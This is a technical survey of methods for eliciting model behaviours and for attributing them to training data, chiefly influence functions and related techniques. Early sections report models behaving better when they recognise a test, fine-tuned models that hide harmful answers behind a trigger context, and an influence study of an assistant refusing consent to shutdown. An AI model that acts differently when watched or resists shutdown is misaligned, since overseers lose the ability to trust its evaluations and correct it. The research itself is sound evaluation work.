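Transluce, an AI research lab, trains language models to search for prompts that random testing would miss. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), an investigator model receives a description of a behaviour and writes prompts intended to produce it. Another model judges the replies, and training makes the investigator more likely to write the kinds of prompt that succeed. The evaluation measures how often 25 samples for each description succeed.

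That success rate doesn't show how often users would encounter the behaviour. If P(x) is the share of real conversations that contain prompt x, and q(x) is the probability of the behaviour given that prompt, then

overall rate = sum over x of P(x) × q(x)

The search finds prompts with a high q(x), but P(x) may be tiny. In principle, if the investigator writes x with a known probability s(x), a researcher can correct for the search by weighting each result by P(x)/s(x). But P(x) is hard to estimate, and a few prompts with very large weights can dominate the total. The estimate also misses any kind of prompt that the investigator never writes. Finding a natural-looking prompt that produces the behaviour is still good evidence that the behaviour isn't negligible, but a failed search may only mean that the investigator wasn't good enough to find one.

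*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) later extended the search to conversations with more than one turn. *AuditBench* (2026) tests investigators on models with known hidden behaviours, so it can measure how many of those behaviours they miss. It used 16 runs of an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 for each combination of model and set of tools, because a single run was not reliable enough.

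OpenAI estimates how often a behaviour will occur in ordinary use by replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes having a new model respond in contexts from past production traffic, then checking the resulting predictions against real traffic after release. OpenAI reports that these predictions were generally better than those from traditional evaluations. It says the work covered 20 categories of undesired behaviour in GPT-5-series reasoning models and used only conversations from users who allow such use of their data. The method needs a great many conversations to detect very rare behaviours, so OpenAI keeps its traditional stress tests for those.

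### When the prompt looks like a test

Real conversations also contain few signs of a test, which matters because a model that recognises an evaluation may behave better than it would in use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), misbehaviour reliably increased when experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in 2025 removed this awareness from models' reasoning.

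The size of the effect varies widely between settings. Järviniemi and colleagues found that implying humans would review the model's actions had only small effects on its behaviour. They also varied the label for the model's written reasoning, and one label common in published safety tests had a small but detectable effect on the most capable models. In the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflicts and threats changed the odds that the model would mention being tested by at most a factor of 2.

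*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared how often models' reasoning openly committed to a stated preference when the preference came from the user and when it came from a tool. It also checked whether test awareness affected the result. For 11 of 15 models, under 5% of transcripts in every condition showed signs of test awareness. Removing the transcripts with these signs reduced the difference between user and tool by no more than 0.002 for any model, so expressed awareness hardly affected the finding.

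The possible bias depends on how often the model recognises the test. If it does so in a fraction a of the runs, then

measured rate = (1 − a) × rate when unaware + a × rate when aware

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when unaware and never when aware. If it is aware in 5% of runs, the test would show a misbehaviour rate of 9.5%, which is close enough for most purposes, but if it is aware in 95% of runs, the test would show only 0.5%. Since models often fail to mention hints that change their answers, a low rate of mentioned awareness does not guarantee that awareness is rare.

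A test can also miss a behaviour without the model recognising the test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on bad security advice mixed with ordinary helpful data. The resulting models appeared aligned on the standard questions. But they gave some harmful answers when the prompt also asked for an explanation suited to a complete beginner, which resembled the context of the bad advice. These answers became more common as the share of bad advice in the training data increased. Many real users ask for beginner-level explanations, so a developer who used only the standard questions would have wrongly predicted how the models would behave.

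## Influence functions: estimating the effect of a training example

Changing the prompt can show when a fine-tuned model gives harmful security advice, but not which training examples caused this. To measure each example's effect exactly, a developer would have to retrain the model once for every example, leaving out a different one each time. An influence function uses derivatives to estimate the results of all those runs from the finished model.

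Influence functions come from robust statistics, where researchers wanted to know how far a single odd observation could shift an estimate. *Under the Influence* (2026) traces them to a 1974 paper by Hampel. Koh and Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

### Deriving the formula

Write L(z) for the loss on one example z, and R for the average loss over all n training examples. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise R. If z counts for slightly more than before, by an extra weight ε, training minimises

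R(θ) + ε L(z)

and the best parameters depend on ε. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every value of ε

∇R(θ) + ε ∇L(z) = 0

Increasing ε from zero changes this sum in two ways. The second term grows at the rate ∇L(z). The parameters also move, at some rate dθ/dε, and this changes the first term at the rate H × dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian matrix. (The movement affects the second term too, but only by an amount proportional to ε, which vanishes at ε = 0.) The sum has to stay at zero, so the two changes must cancel:

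H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

The Hessian contains the second derivatives of the average loss, with one row and one column per parameter:

H_ij = ∂²R / ∂θ_i ∂θ_j

Each entry of the Hessian H gives the rate at which the i-th entry of the gradient changes as the j-th parameter increases. Together the entries describe how sharply the loss curves in every direction. Moving the parameters in a steeply curved direction quickly raises the loss on the other training examples, so H⁻¹ makes the step small there and larger in directions where the loss is nearly flat. For example, if the gradient of the loss on z is equally large in two directions with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the parameters move 100 times as far in the second.

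Koh and Liang showed why H⁻¹ matters with a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left H⁻¹ out of the formula, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help the classifier, even though many of them made the correct answer less likely.

An investigator usually cares about a behaviour measure f, such as the log-probability of an answer, and not about the parameters themselves. The chain rule connects the two:

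df/dε = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

A positive value means giving z more weight would make the answer more probable. Each example has weight 1/n in the original average, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. The predicted change in f is then (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z).

The part that takes the most computation, H⁻¹∇f, depends only on the query, so the software can compute it once, then multiply it by the gradient of each training example.

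### A worked example

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model is a single number θ, and the loss is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 4. Every example's loss has a second derivative of 1, so H = 1. The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so dθ/dε = 6. Removing the example means setting ε = −1/4, so the formula predicts that θ falls by 1.5, to 2.5, whereas retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives their mean, 2.

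The prediction falls short because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. Removing 10 removes its pull on θ, but also a quarter of the curvature. The remaining loss, still divided by four, has a second derivative of ¾. Dividing the step of 1.5 by ¾ gives a step of 2, which moves θ from 4 to 2, the exact answer. Koh and Liang's derivation includes this correction, as H + ε∇²L(z), until they drop every term smaller than ε.

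With a million examples, removing one takes away only a millionth of the curvature, so the error is negligible. The error is larger when a large group is removed. In this simple model, the predicted effect of removing a fraction q of the data is 1 − q times the true effect, so the estimate for removing half of the data is half the true effect. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added second-order terms for such groups, which brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

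If the behaviour measure f is curved, the estimate has a further error, because the formula extends the slope of f in a straight line. Suppose f is the loss on a new number, 5. Before 10 is removed, f is ½(4 − 5)² = 0.5. The formula predicts that removing 10 will raise f by 1.5, to 2.0, but the true value after retraining is ½(2 − 5)² = 4.5. Even with the correct change in θ, the straight-line estimate would be only 2.5.

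Rough estimates like these can still identify the right examples. Koh and Liang used data on 20,000 diabetic patients to train a model to predict which of them would return to hospital. Before training, they removed most of the children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made mistakes on many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from the model's parameters, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one of these mistakes, the four children in the training data scored 30 to 40 times as high as the next highest example.

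### What the formula estimates in a language model

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Koh and Liang's classifier for all ten handwritten digits met this condition, and the predicted effects of removing a training image closely matched the results of retraining without it.

Influence functions assume that training ended at the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of language models. Developers stop training well before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient is not zero. The loss is also flat in some directions, where the Hessian H has no inverse, and curves downwards in others, where the formula can give a step in the wrong direction. The size of H is also a problem, because it has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters.

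The usual remedy for the flat and downward-curving directions is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the average over the training data of

JᵀH_yJ

where J contains the rates at which the model's outputs change with its parameters, and H_y is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. G leaves out the curvature of the network itself, and with the usual losses it never curves downwards. The term λI, called damping, adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, so an inverse always exists. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) still describes this as standard practice. In the example with the four numbers, damping of 0.25 would shrink the predicted shift from 1.5 to 1.5/1.25 = 1.2.

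These changes also affect what the result means. Bae and colleagues, who found that most of the mismatch with retraining came from differences in the question, worked out which question the modified formula does answer. They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It consists of the parameters θ that minimise

average of D(new outputs, old outputs) + ε L(z) + (λ/2) |θ − θ_s|²

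where θ_s are the finished model's parameters. D, the Bregman divergence, measures how far the outputs on the training data have moved. For squared error it is half the squared difference. In other words, the PBRF is what happens when someone adjusts the finished model to fit z slightly better or worse, while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were.

To compare the two questions, Bae and colleagues trained several networks on handwritten digits and deleted 20 random training images, one at a time. They measured how well the influence estimates correlated with three versions of the actual change in test loss:

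| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The figures in the first two columns are very uncertain because they come from only 20 images, but they show no sign of a reliable relationship. The match with the PBRF is much better, although the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52, which matters because investigators mostly use the scores to rank examples.

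Koh and Liang had reported a correlation of 0.86 between their estimates and the results of continued training, for a network that had not reached a minimum. Their network had only 2,616 parameters, and they tested the 100 images with the largest estimated influence instead of a random selection. Large effects are easier to predict, which may explain much of the difference.

The PBRF helps developers find mislabelled or unusually influential examples. It is less suited to studying how an ability first formed, because it describes small adjustments to a model that already has the ability.

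### EK-FAC: a compact version of the curvature

G + λI has as many entries as H, so it is also too large to write out for a language model. Older methods such as LiSSA avoid writing it out by approximating H⁻¹∇f through a series of small corrections. This can take thousands of corrections, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and the software has to start again for every query.

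Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, instead fitted a compact approximation once per model and reused it for every query. The approximation has the long name of eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC. It works as follows:

1. Treat the layers as independent, so that G splits into one separate block per layer.
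2. Split each block into two small matrices. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs, a, and the gradient at its outputs, s. If a and s are independent, the block is approximately A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ssᵀ. The symbol ⊗, the Kronecker product, means multiplying every entry of A by the whole of S.
3. Find the eigenvectors of A and S, which are the directions in which each matrix only stretches or shrinks. Combining one from each gives a direction in the space of the layer's weights.
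4. Measure the average squared gradient along each combined direction and use it as the curvature there.
5. Add λ to each of these values. To multiply a gradient by the inverse, express it in the combined directions and divide by the values.

Step 4 is the "eigenvalue correction". The earlier method, K-FAC, estimates the curvature along a direction by multiplying the eigenvalues of A and S. This product can be wrong because a and s are not fully independent, so EK-FAC uses the measured value instead. For example, if the eigenvalues are 2 and 3 but the measured value is 10, K-FAC uses 6 and EK-FAC uses 10.

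For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block of G has 16 trillion entries. Storing A and S instead takes 17 million entries, and the correction adds 4 million more.

Grosse and colleagues checked the approximation against the PBRF on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and was orders of magnitude faster for several queries. Both methods did better than multiplying the two gradients directly, without curvature. They did not test how well the PBRF itself captures what happens in training, and they expected it to miss large reorganisations of a model's internal computation.

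### The cost of the training gradients

EK-FAC approximates the curvature with little compute, but the investigator still needs a gradient for every training document. Calculating these gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining did.

Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. First, they used TF-IDF, a standard search method, to pick the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive tokens with the query, and computed gradients only for those. This took little computation, but it excluded documents that might influence an answer without sharing its words. Second, they processed many queries at once. They compressed each query's gradient enough to keep hundreds in memory, then went through the training data once and compared each document with every query. The compression changed the scores very little.

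An investigator who expects to run more queries later would prefer to store the training gradients, but they are enormous. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, so 5 million documents would need 70 million gigabytes. The solution in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), called LoGra, is to project each gradient into a much smaller space. If P is a matrix with few rows, the software stores g̃ = Pg instead of the full gradient g, and calculates the score from the short versions:

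score ≈ −g̃_query · (G̃ + λI)⁻¹ g̃_z

G̃ is the curvature in the smaller space. With 10,000 numbers per document, the same 5 million documents would take about 100 gigabytes. The gradient of a layer is a product of its inputs and its output gradients, so software can shrink these two parts separately without building the full gradient.

Projection discards any part of a gradient outside the smaller space, so two documents with different effects can look alike. LoGra was about as accurate as methods that need more computing resources in tests that compared its predictions with the effects of actually changing the data. Storage is still a problem for very large corpora, and *LoRIF*, the method behind the 500-model evaluation described earlier, is designed to reduce it further.

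### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied them to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In most experiments, they scanned at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens each.

In one query, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training sequences all shared short strings of tokens with this exchange, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning; one was about Israeli coalition politics. For the largest model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads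 with its crew to stay. The next was about a man close to death in a desert.

The pattern was similar for a word problem about selling hair clips. A top sequence for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips on a lift cable, while the largest model's top sequences contained worked solutions to mathematics problems. The team also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish. The English sequences that had influenced the original queries had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

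EK-FAC treats layers separately, so it can also show which layers a document affected. On average, the influence was spread evenly across the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model. It was concentrated in the upper layers for famous quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics and programming. Many earlier studies used only the last layer to save time, which would have missed much of this influence.

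No single training document explained an ordinary answer. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Famous quotations were the exception, since the 100 most influential sequences for them all contained nearly the same passage.

Influence also depended on word order, which was less expected. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the answer "George Washington", the influential sequences nearly always mentioned the office before the name. Grosse and colleagues then tested this with artificial training sequences. Reversing the order of the key phrases reduced the influence to almost zero, even though the fact was the same. This fits the celebrity test described earlier, in which Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model could rarely produce a name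 from a description.

The evidence that abstraction increases with model size is weaker, because it depends partly on how people interpret the top-ranked documents. Grosse and colleagues set aside sequences whose influence came from just a few tokens, since these often seemed irrelevant, but they did not know whether such scores were errors or real effects. They also sometimes showed the second- or third-ranked sequence instead of the first because it was more interesting. The translation experiment partly avoids this problem because it compares influence scores for a fixed set of documents.

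For the shutdown query, they concluded that the assistant was probably imitating similar characters in its training data, not planning to protect itself. That is plausible, but the answer came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the influence scores came from smaller pretrained models. The scores therefore help explain why a model could produce such an answer, but not why the assistant gave it instead of politely agreeing to be shut down.

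Researchers still use much of this method. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, uses damped EK-FAC and interprets the scores as estimates of the PBRF. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) limits the calculation to the MLP layers, as Grosse and colleagues did, but applies it to fine-tuning data and fits the curvature on the entire dataset.

Researchers often divide each score by the size of the training example's gradient, because otherwise a few documents with very large gradients can dominate every ranking. The grammar study does this to favour sentences whose gradients point in the same direction as the query's. But a normalised score no longer estimates the effect of removing the document, because that effect depends on the gradient's size.

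Some researchers leave out the curvature. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) gives the full formula but ranks examples by the cosine similarity between gradients at the last checkpoint, partly because the Hessian takes so much computation. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested.

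### Facts and procedures

When a model solves a mathematics problem, it may be recalling a solution from its training data or applying a method it has learned. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC influence functions to look for signs of each. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions required two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line, or solving a linear equation. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each influence score by the answer's total negative log-probability.

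If a model applies a general method, the same documents should help with every question of the same type, whereas if it recalls each solution separately, different questions should depend on different documents. For the reasoning questions, a document's score on one question was correlated with its score on others of the same type, most strongly for questions about slopes in the larger model. Most factual questions showed no such correlation.

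Ruis and colleagues checked whether the correlation arose only because the reasoning questions looked alike. They wrote control questions that were similar on the surface but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. Some of the original correlation seemed to come from how the models formatted their steps, but most of it seemed to come from the method used to solve the questions.

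They also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers, after dividing each document's score by the size of its gradient to reduce noise. They found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The larger model's share was probably lower because its factual questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found an answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, yet documents outside the top 500 contained steps of the solution for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

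Explanations of the method often ranked highly instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included a document that showed how to calculate a slope, either as a formula or in code. One was a JavaScript function that worked out the equation of a line. Material from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared about ten times as often near the top as in the data overall.

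Another possible explanation is that the models may have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. The 5 million sampled documents contained 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely for sums as simple as these and point out that the top-ranked documents were clearly relevant.

The team also made compromises by taking the query gradients from fine-tuned models but the document gradients from the base models, and by ignoring the fine-tuning data. In their retraining test, removing the highest-ranked documents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. But that test used fine-tuning data, and nobody retrained the models without the pretraining documents about slopes.

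Later experiments tested the broader idea by training models directly. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that training first on the output of simple algorithms improved different reasoning skills depending on the algorithm. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), a short first phase on such data improved later training on language, code and mathematics. These results make it more credible that models learn reusable procedures from data that contain no relevant facts, but they don't confirm that Command R learned about slopes from the documents that Ruis and colleagues identified, because artificial sequences are very different from a web page that explains a formula.

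### Tracing the origin of a model component

The behaviour measure f can be any differentiable function of the parameters, so it doesn't have to describe an output. *Concept Influence*, for example, uses a direction in the model's internal state. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) uses a measure of how well one attention head performs its function, to look for the training data that produced that head.

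They concentrated on induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier in the text. If a text contains "Dr Okafor" and later "Dr" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more probable as the next word. Their formula has the same form as before:

score = −∇L(z) · Ĥ⁻¹∇f_probe

Here f_probe measures the head's performance on a set of test sequences. The gradients and the EK-FAC approximation Ĥ cover only that head's parameters, which focuses the analysis on one component and greatly reduces the computation.

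Chen and colleagues worked with the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 160 million parameters and published training data. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they scored every sequence from the period of training when the heads first appear. The highest-ranked sequences were full of repetition: XML files, LaTeX documents, code, database records, and strings of nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg".

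The models are small enough to retrain, so the team could test these rankings directly. In one set of runs they blocked the highest-scoring sequences, at most 10% of the total, from changing the parameters, and in another they added extra copies of those sequences. They kept everything else the same as in the original training, including the data order and random seeds. Blocking the sequences delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads appear sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen sequences had almost no effect. The results were similar for a second kind of head, which attends to the previous token.

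In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the intervention, and induction scores still rose noticeably when the team randomly blocked 95% of all sequences. These results suggest something weaker than the team's claim that the selected sequences are necessary for the heads to develop. The high-scoring data seem to control how quickly the heads form, while text in general contains enough repetition to produce them eventually.

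The models also became better at learning from examples in the prompt when the interventions strengthened their induction heads, and worse when the interventions weakened them. Chen and colleagues take this as direct causal evidence that the heads support this ability. The evidence is suggestive, but repetitive text could also teach other parts of the model to use earlier examples. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could switch off the induction heads in the model trained on extra repetition and see whether the improvement disappears.

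The most practical result for developers is that artificial data made induction heads form faster in every model size the team tried, even though the patterns in the data came from the smallest model. The team had a language model describe the patterns in the highest-ranked sequences and write code to generate more text like them. If this also worked for other components, developers could do the compute-intensive tracing on a small model and apply the result to a larger one. Chen and colleagues have traced heads in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining those models would have taken too much compute, so nobody has tested whether the sequences they found have the same effect at that scale.

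## Other ways to find the responsible training data

Influence functions need a gradient for every training document, and they describe only small adjustments to a finished model. Some alternatives search the training text without using the model. Others use checkpoints saved during training or compare models trained on different parts of the data.

### Searching the training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool from AI2 that finds exact matches between a model's response and its training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training.

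The search is fast because AI2 sorted the data in advance into a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. A program can look up a phrase in it the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary, by opening it in the middle and discarding half each time. About 40 halvings are enough for a trillion positions. OLMoTrace does this for the text starting at each token of the response. If the data don't contain all of that text, the longest partial match is next to where the full text would have been, so one lookup still finds it.

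The tool then drops matches that lie inside longer ones, keeps those with the longest and rarest wording (about one for every 20 tokens of the response), and fetches up to 10 documents for each. In tests on 98 conversations, this took 4.46 seconds per response on a machine without graphics processors, but the index needed 40 terabytes of fast disk space.

When OLMo correctly solved a competition problem in combinatorics, the tool found a line of arithmetic from its solution word for word in the post-training data. The match proves that the developer trained the model on that line, but not that the model would have failed without it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matched documents as causes of the response or as evidence that it is true.

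A missing match is also weak evidence, because a small change in wording can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on excerpts of 7 tokens, but on those of more than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than another method did, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share.

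Matches can also be in a part of the response that the investigator isn't studying. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's answers to moral questions. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions. Decisions are short, so their share was bound to be small, but the matches still reveal very little about why the model made them.

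BM25, a standard method for ranking search results, doesn't need exact phrases. It gives a document d a score for each word t that it shares with the query:

score = sum over t of IDF(t) × f(k + 1) / [f + k(1 − b + b × length of d / average length)]

Here f is the number of times t occurs in d, and IDF(t) is larger for rarer words. The settings k and b are often about 1.2 and 0.75. With these values, one occurrence of a word in a document of average length adds IDF(t), and ten occurrences add just under 2 × IDF(t), so a document can't reach the top by repeating one word.

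Embedding similarity can also find paraphrases that share no words with the query. A separate model turns each passage into a vector, and the search returns the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's.

BM25 and embedding similarity do not use the model under investigation, so they would return the same documents for any model. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen models on web text mixed with copies of problems from a mathematics benchmark. A text encoder found the copies for 89.8% of the problems that the models had memorised and 94.2% of those they had not. Finding a copy therefore did not indicate whether it had affected the model.

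### Influential passages that do not state the fact

Text search and influence can be compared directly on simple facts. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained it on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages with 160 billion tokens, and scored every passage with a gradient method called TrackStar:

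1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the passage, and divide each entry by its typical size during training, which the training software had recorded.
2. Project the result down to 65,536 numbers.
3. Shrink the components that are large for most queries of the same kind, since these mostly reflect the format of the question.
4. Scale the vector to length 1.

The passage's influence score is the dot product of this vector and the query's vector, which is prepared in the same way. The vectors for the whole corpus take up 87 terabytes, but the investigator can reuse them for every new query.

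The queries were 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. For each fact, the team checked whether any of each method's ten top-ranked passages stated it. They also used a single extra training step to measure each passage's tail-patch score.

BM25 found a passage that stated the fact for 84.5% of the queries, while TrackStar found one for 51.5%. But training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's. In a smaller test on sentences from Wikipedia, training on the sentences TrackStar retrieved had more effect than training on sentences known to state the fact (0.90% against 0.52%).

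Many of the influential passages supported a good guess. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name, which probably helped the model associate the name with Ethiopia and answer "Addis Ababa". For a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other results were noise, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which advertised a podcast about games and comics.

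TrackStar also found a passage that supported the model's answer for 28.5% of the queries where that answer was marked wrong. Many of these answers were acceptable. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the answer key had "comedian".

Despite these results, passages stating a fact may still have been important when the model first learned it. The tail-patch score tests only the finished model, which may learn little more from a fact it already knows. Chang and colleagues suspect this is one reason fewer of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact when it was very common. Detecting such early effects requires gradients from earlier in training.

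### Adding up effects over the training history

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method called TracIn that uses saved checkpoints. A training step on an example z changes the parameters by −η∇L(z), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The loss on a query q therefore falls by about η∇L(z) · ∇L(q). Adding this up over the checkpoints gives the score:

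TracIn(z, q) = sum over checkpoints c of η_c ∇L(z; θ_c) · ∇L(q; θ_c)

A positive score means that training on z reduced the loss on q. Here is an invented example for a model with two parameters:

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Gradient for z | Gradient for q | Dot product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | (2, 1) | (3, −1) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Late | 0.05 | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.1 | −0.005 |

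The total is 0.495, so z helped the model with the query, and nearly all of that help came early. An investigator with only the late checkpoint would conclude that z was slightly harmful.

TracIn needs no curvature matrix, but it needs a gradient for every example at every checkpoint. According to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), the formula assumes that the model is trained on each example once between checkpoints, and it overestimates the influence of unusual examples with very large gradients. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the exact version assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, and training that way would be far too slow in practice.

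TracIn also ignores what later training does to each change. Suppose a step moves a parameter in a direction where the loss has a curvature of 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, every later step shrinks the change by a factor of 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, and after ten steps only 11% of it remains. To account for this, unrolled differentiation follows the change through the rest of training. If z was in the batch at step t and training ended at step T, the effect of leaving it out of that step is approximately

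η_t ∇L(q; θ_T) · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ∇L(z; θ_t)

where each H is the curvature at that step. The result depends on when the model saw the example, which ordinary influence functions ignore.

Doing this for every step of a long run takes too much computation, so SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), divides training into a few segments. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), SOURCE assumes that the statistics of the gradients and curvature stay the same within each segment, so a single formula can replace all the steps in it.

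SOURCE and influence functions differ most in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Where the curvature is 0.01, an influence function multiplies the gradient by 1/0.01 = 100, as if training had continued until the parameter stopped moving. In 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter would move only (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰)/0.01, or about 9.5, times the gradient.

### Where these estimates go wrong

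In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues measured the errors of methods that follow the training history. They left one example out of one training step, kept the rest of the run the same, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted change.

The largest error the team could correct came from using the wrong training rule. The usual formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers nearly always train language models with AdamW, which sets a separate step size for each parameter using running averages of the gradient and its square. Leaving out an example therefore changes the averages that later steps use. When the team continued GPT-2's pretraining on Wikipedia text at the lowest learning rate they tried, a formula that included these averages raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.48 to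 0.84. For Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67.

Most of the remaining error came from treating each step's effect as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. When the learning rate was 12 times as high, the corrected formula's correlation for Llama fell to 0.28. The scores are therefore most reliable for examples used near the end of training and when the learning rate is low.

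The team also derived a way to estimate each score's error without retraining. In small image classifiers, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors. If the method also works for language models, investigators could use it to decide which scores to ignore. The largest model in the study had about a billion parameters, and its training was far shorter than a pretraining run.

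### Learning from many training runs

A developer who can afford many training runs doesn't need gradients. *Datamodels* (2022), by Ilyas and colleagues, trains a large number of models on random subsets of the data and fits a formula that predicts their behaviour from the examples they saw:

behaviour ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_n v_n

Here v_i is 1 if the subset contains example i and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights w are the attribution scores. ContextCite fits this kind of formula to deletions from a prompt, but each deletion from the training data requires a new training run.

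Ilyas and colleagues tested the formulas on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with subsets they had not used for fitting. They trained 100 models on each subset and averaged the results to reduce random variation. The predictions matched the averages almost perfectly, which shows that adding up separate effects can work well even for a neural network. But the accuracy depends on the number of models trained, so the method isn't practical for pretraining large language models.

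Park and colleagues designed TRAK to estimate similar scores from far fewer models. It treats a trained model's output as a linear function of its parameters near their final values. This turns predicting the output into an ordinary regression problem, which has a known formula for each training example's effect. To keep the calculation manageable, TRAK projects the gradients into a smaller space. It then averages the results over several models. For each model, it needs one gradient per training example and one per query, so 10 models and a million training examples require about 10 million gradients.

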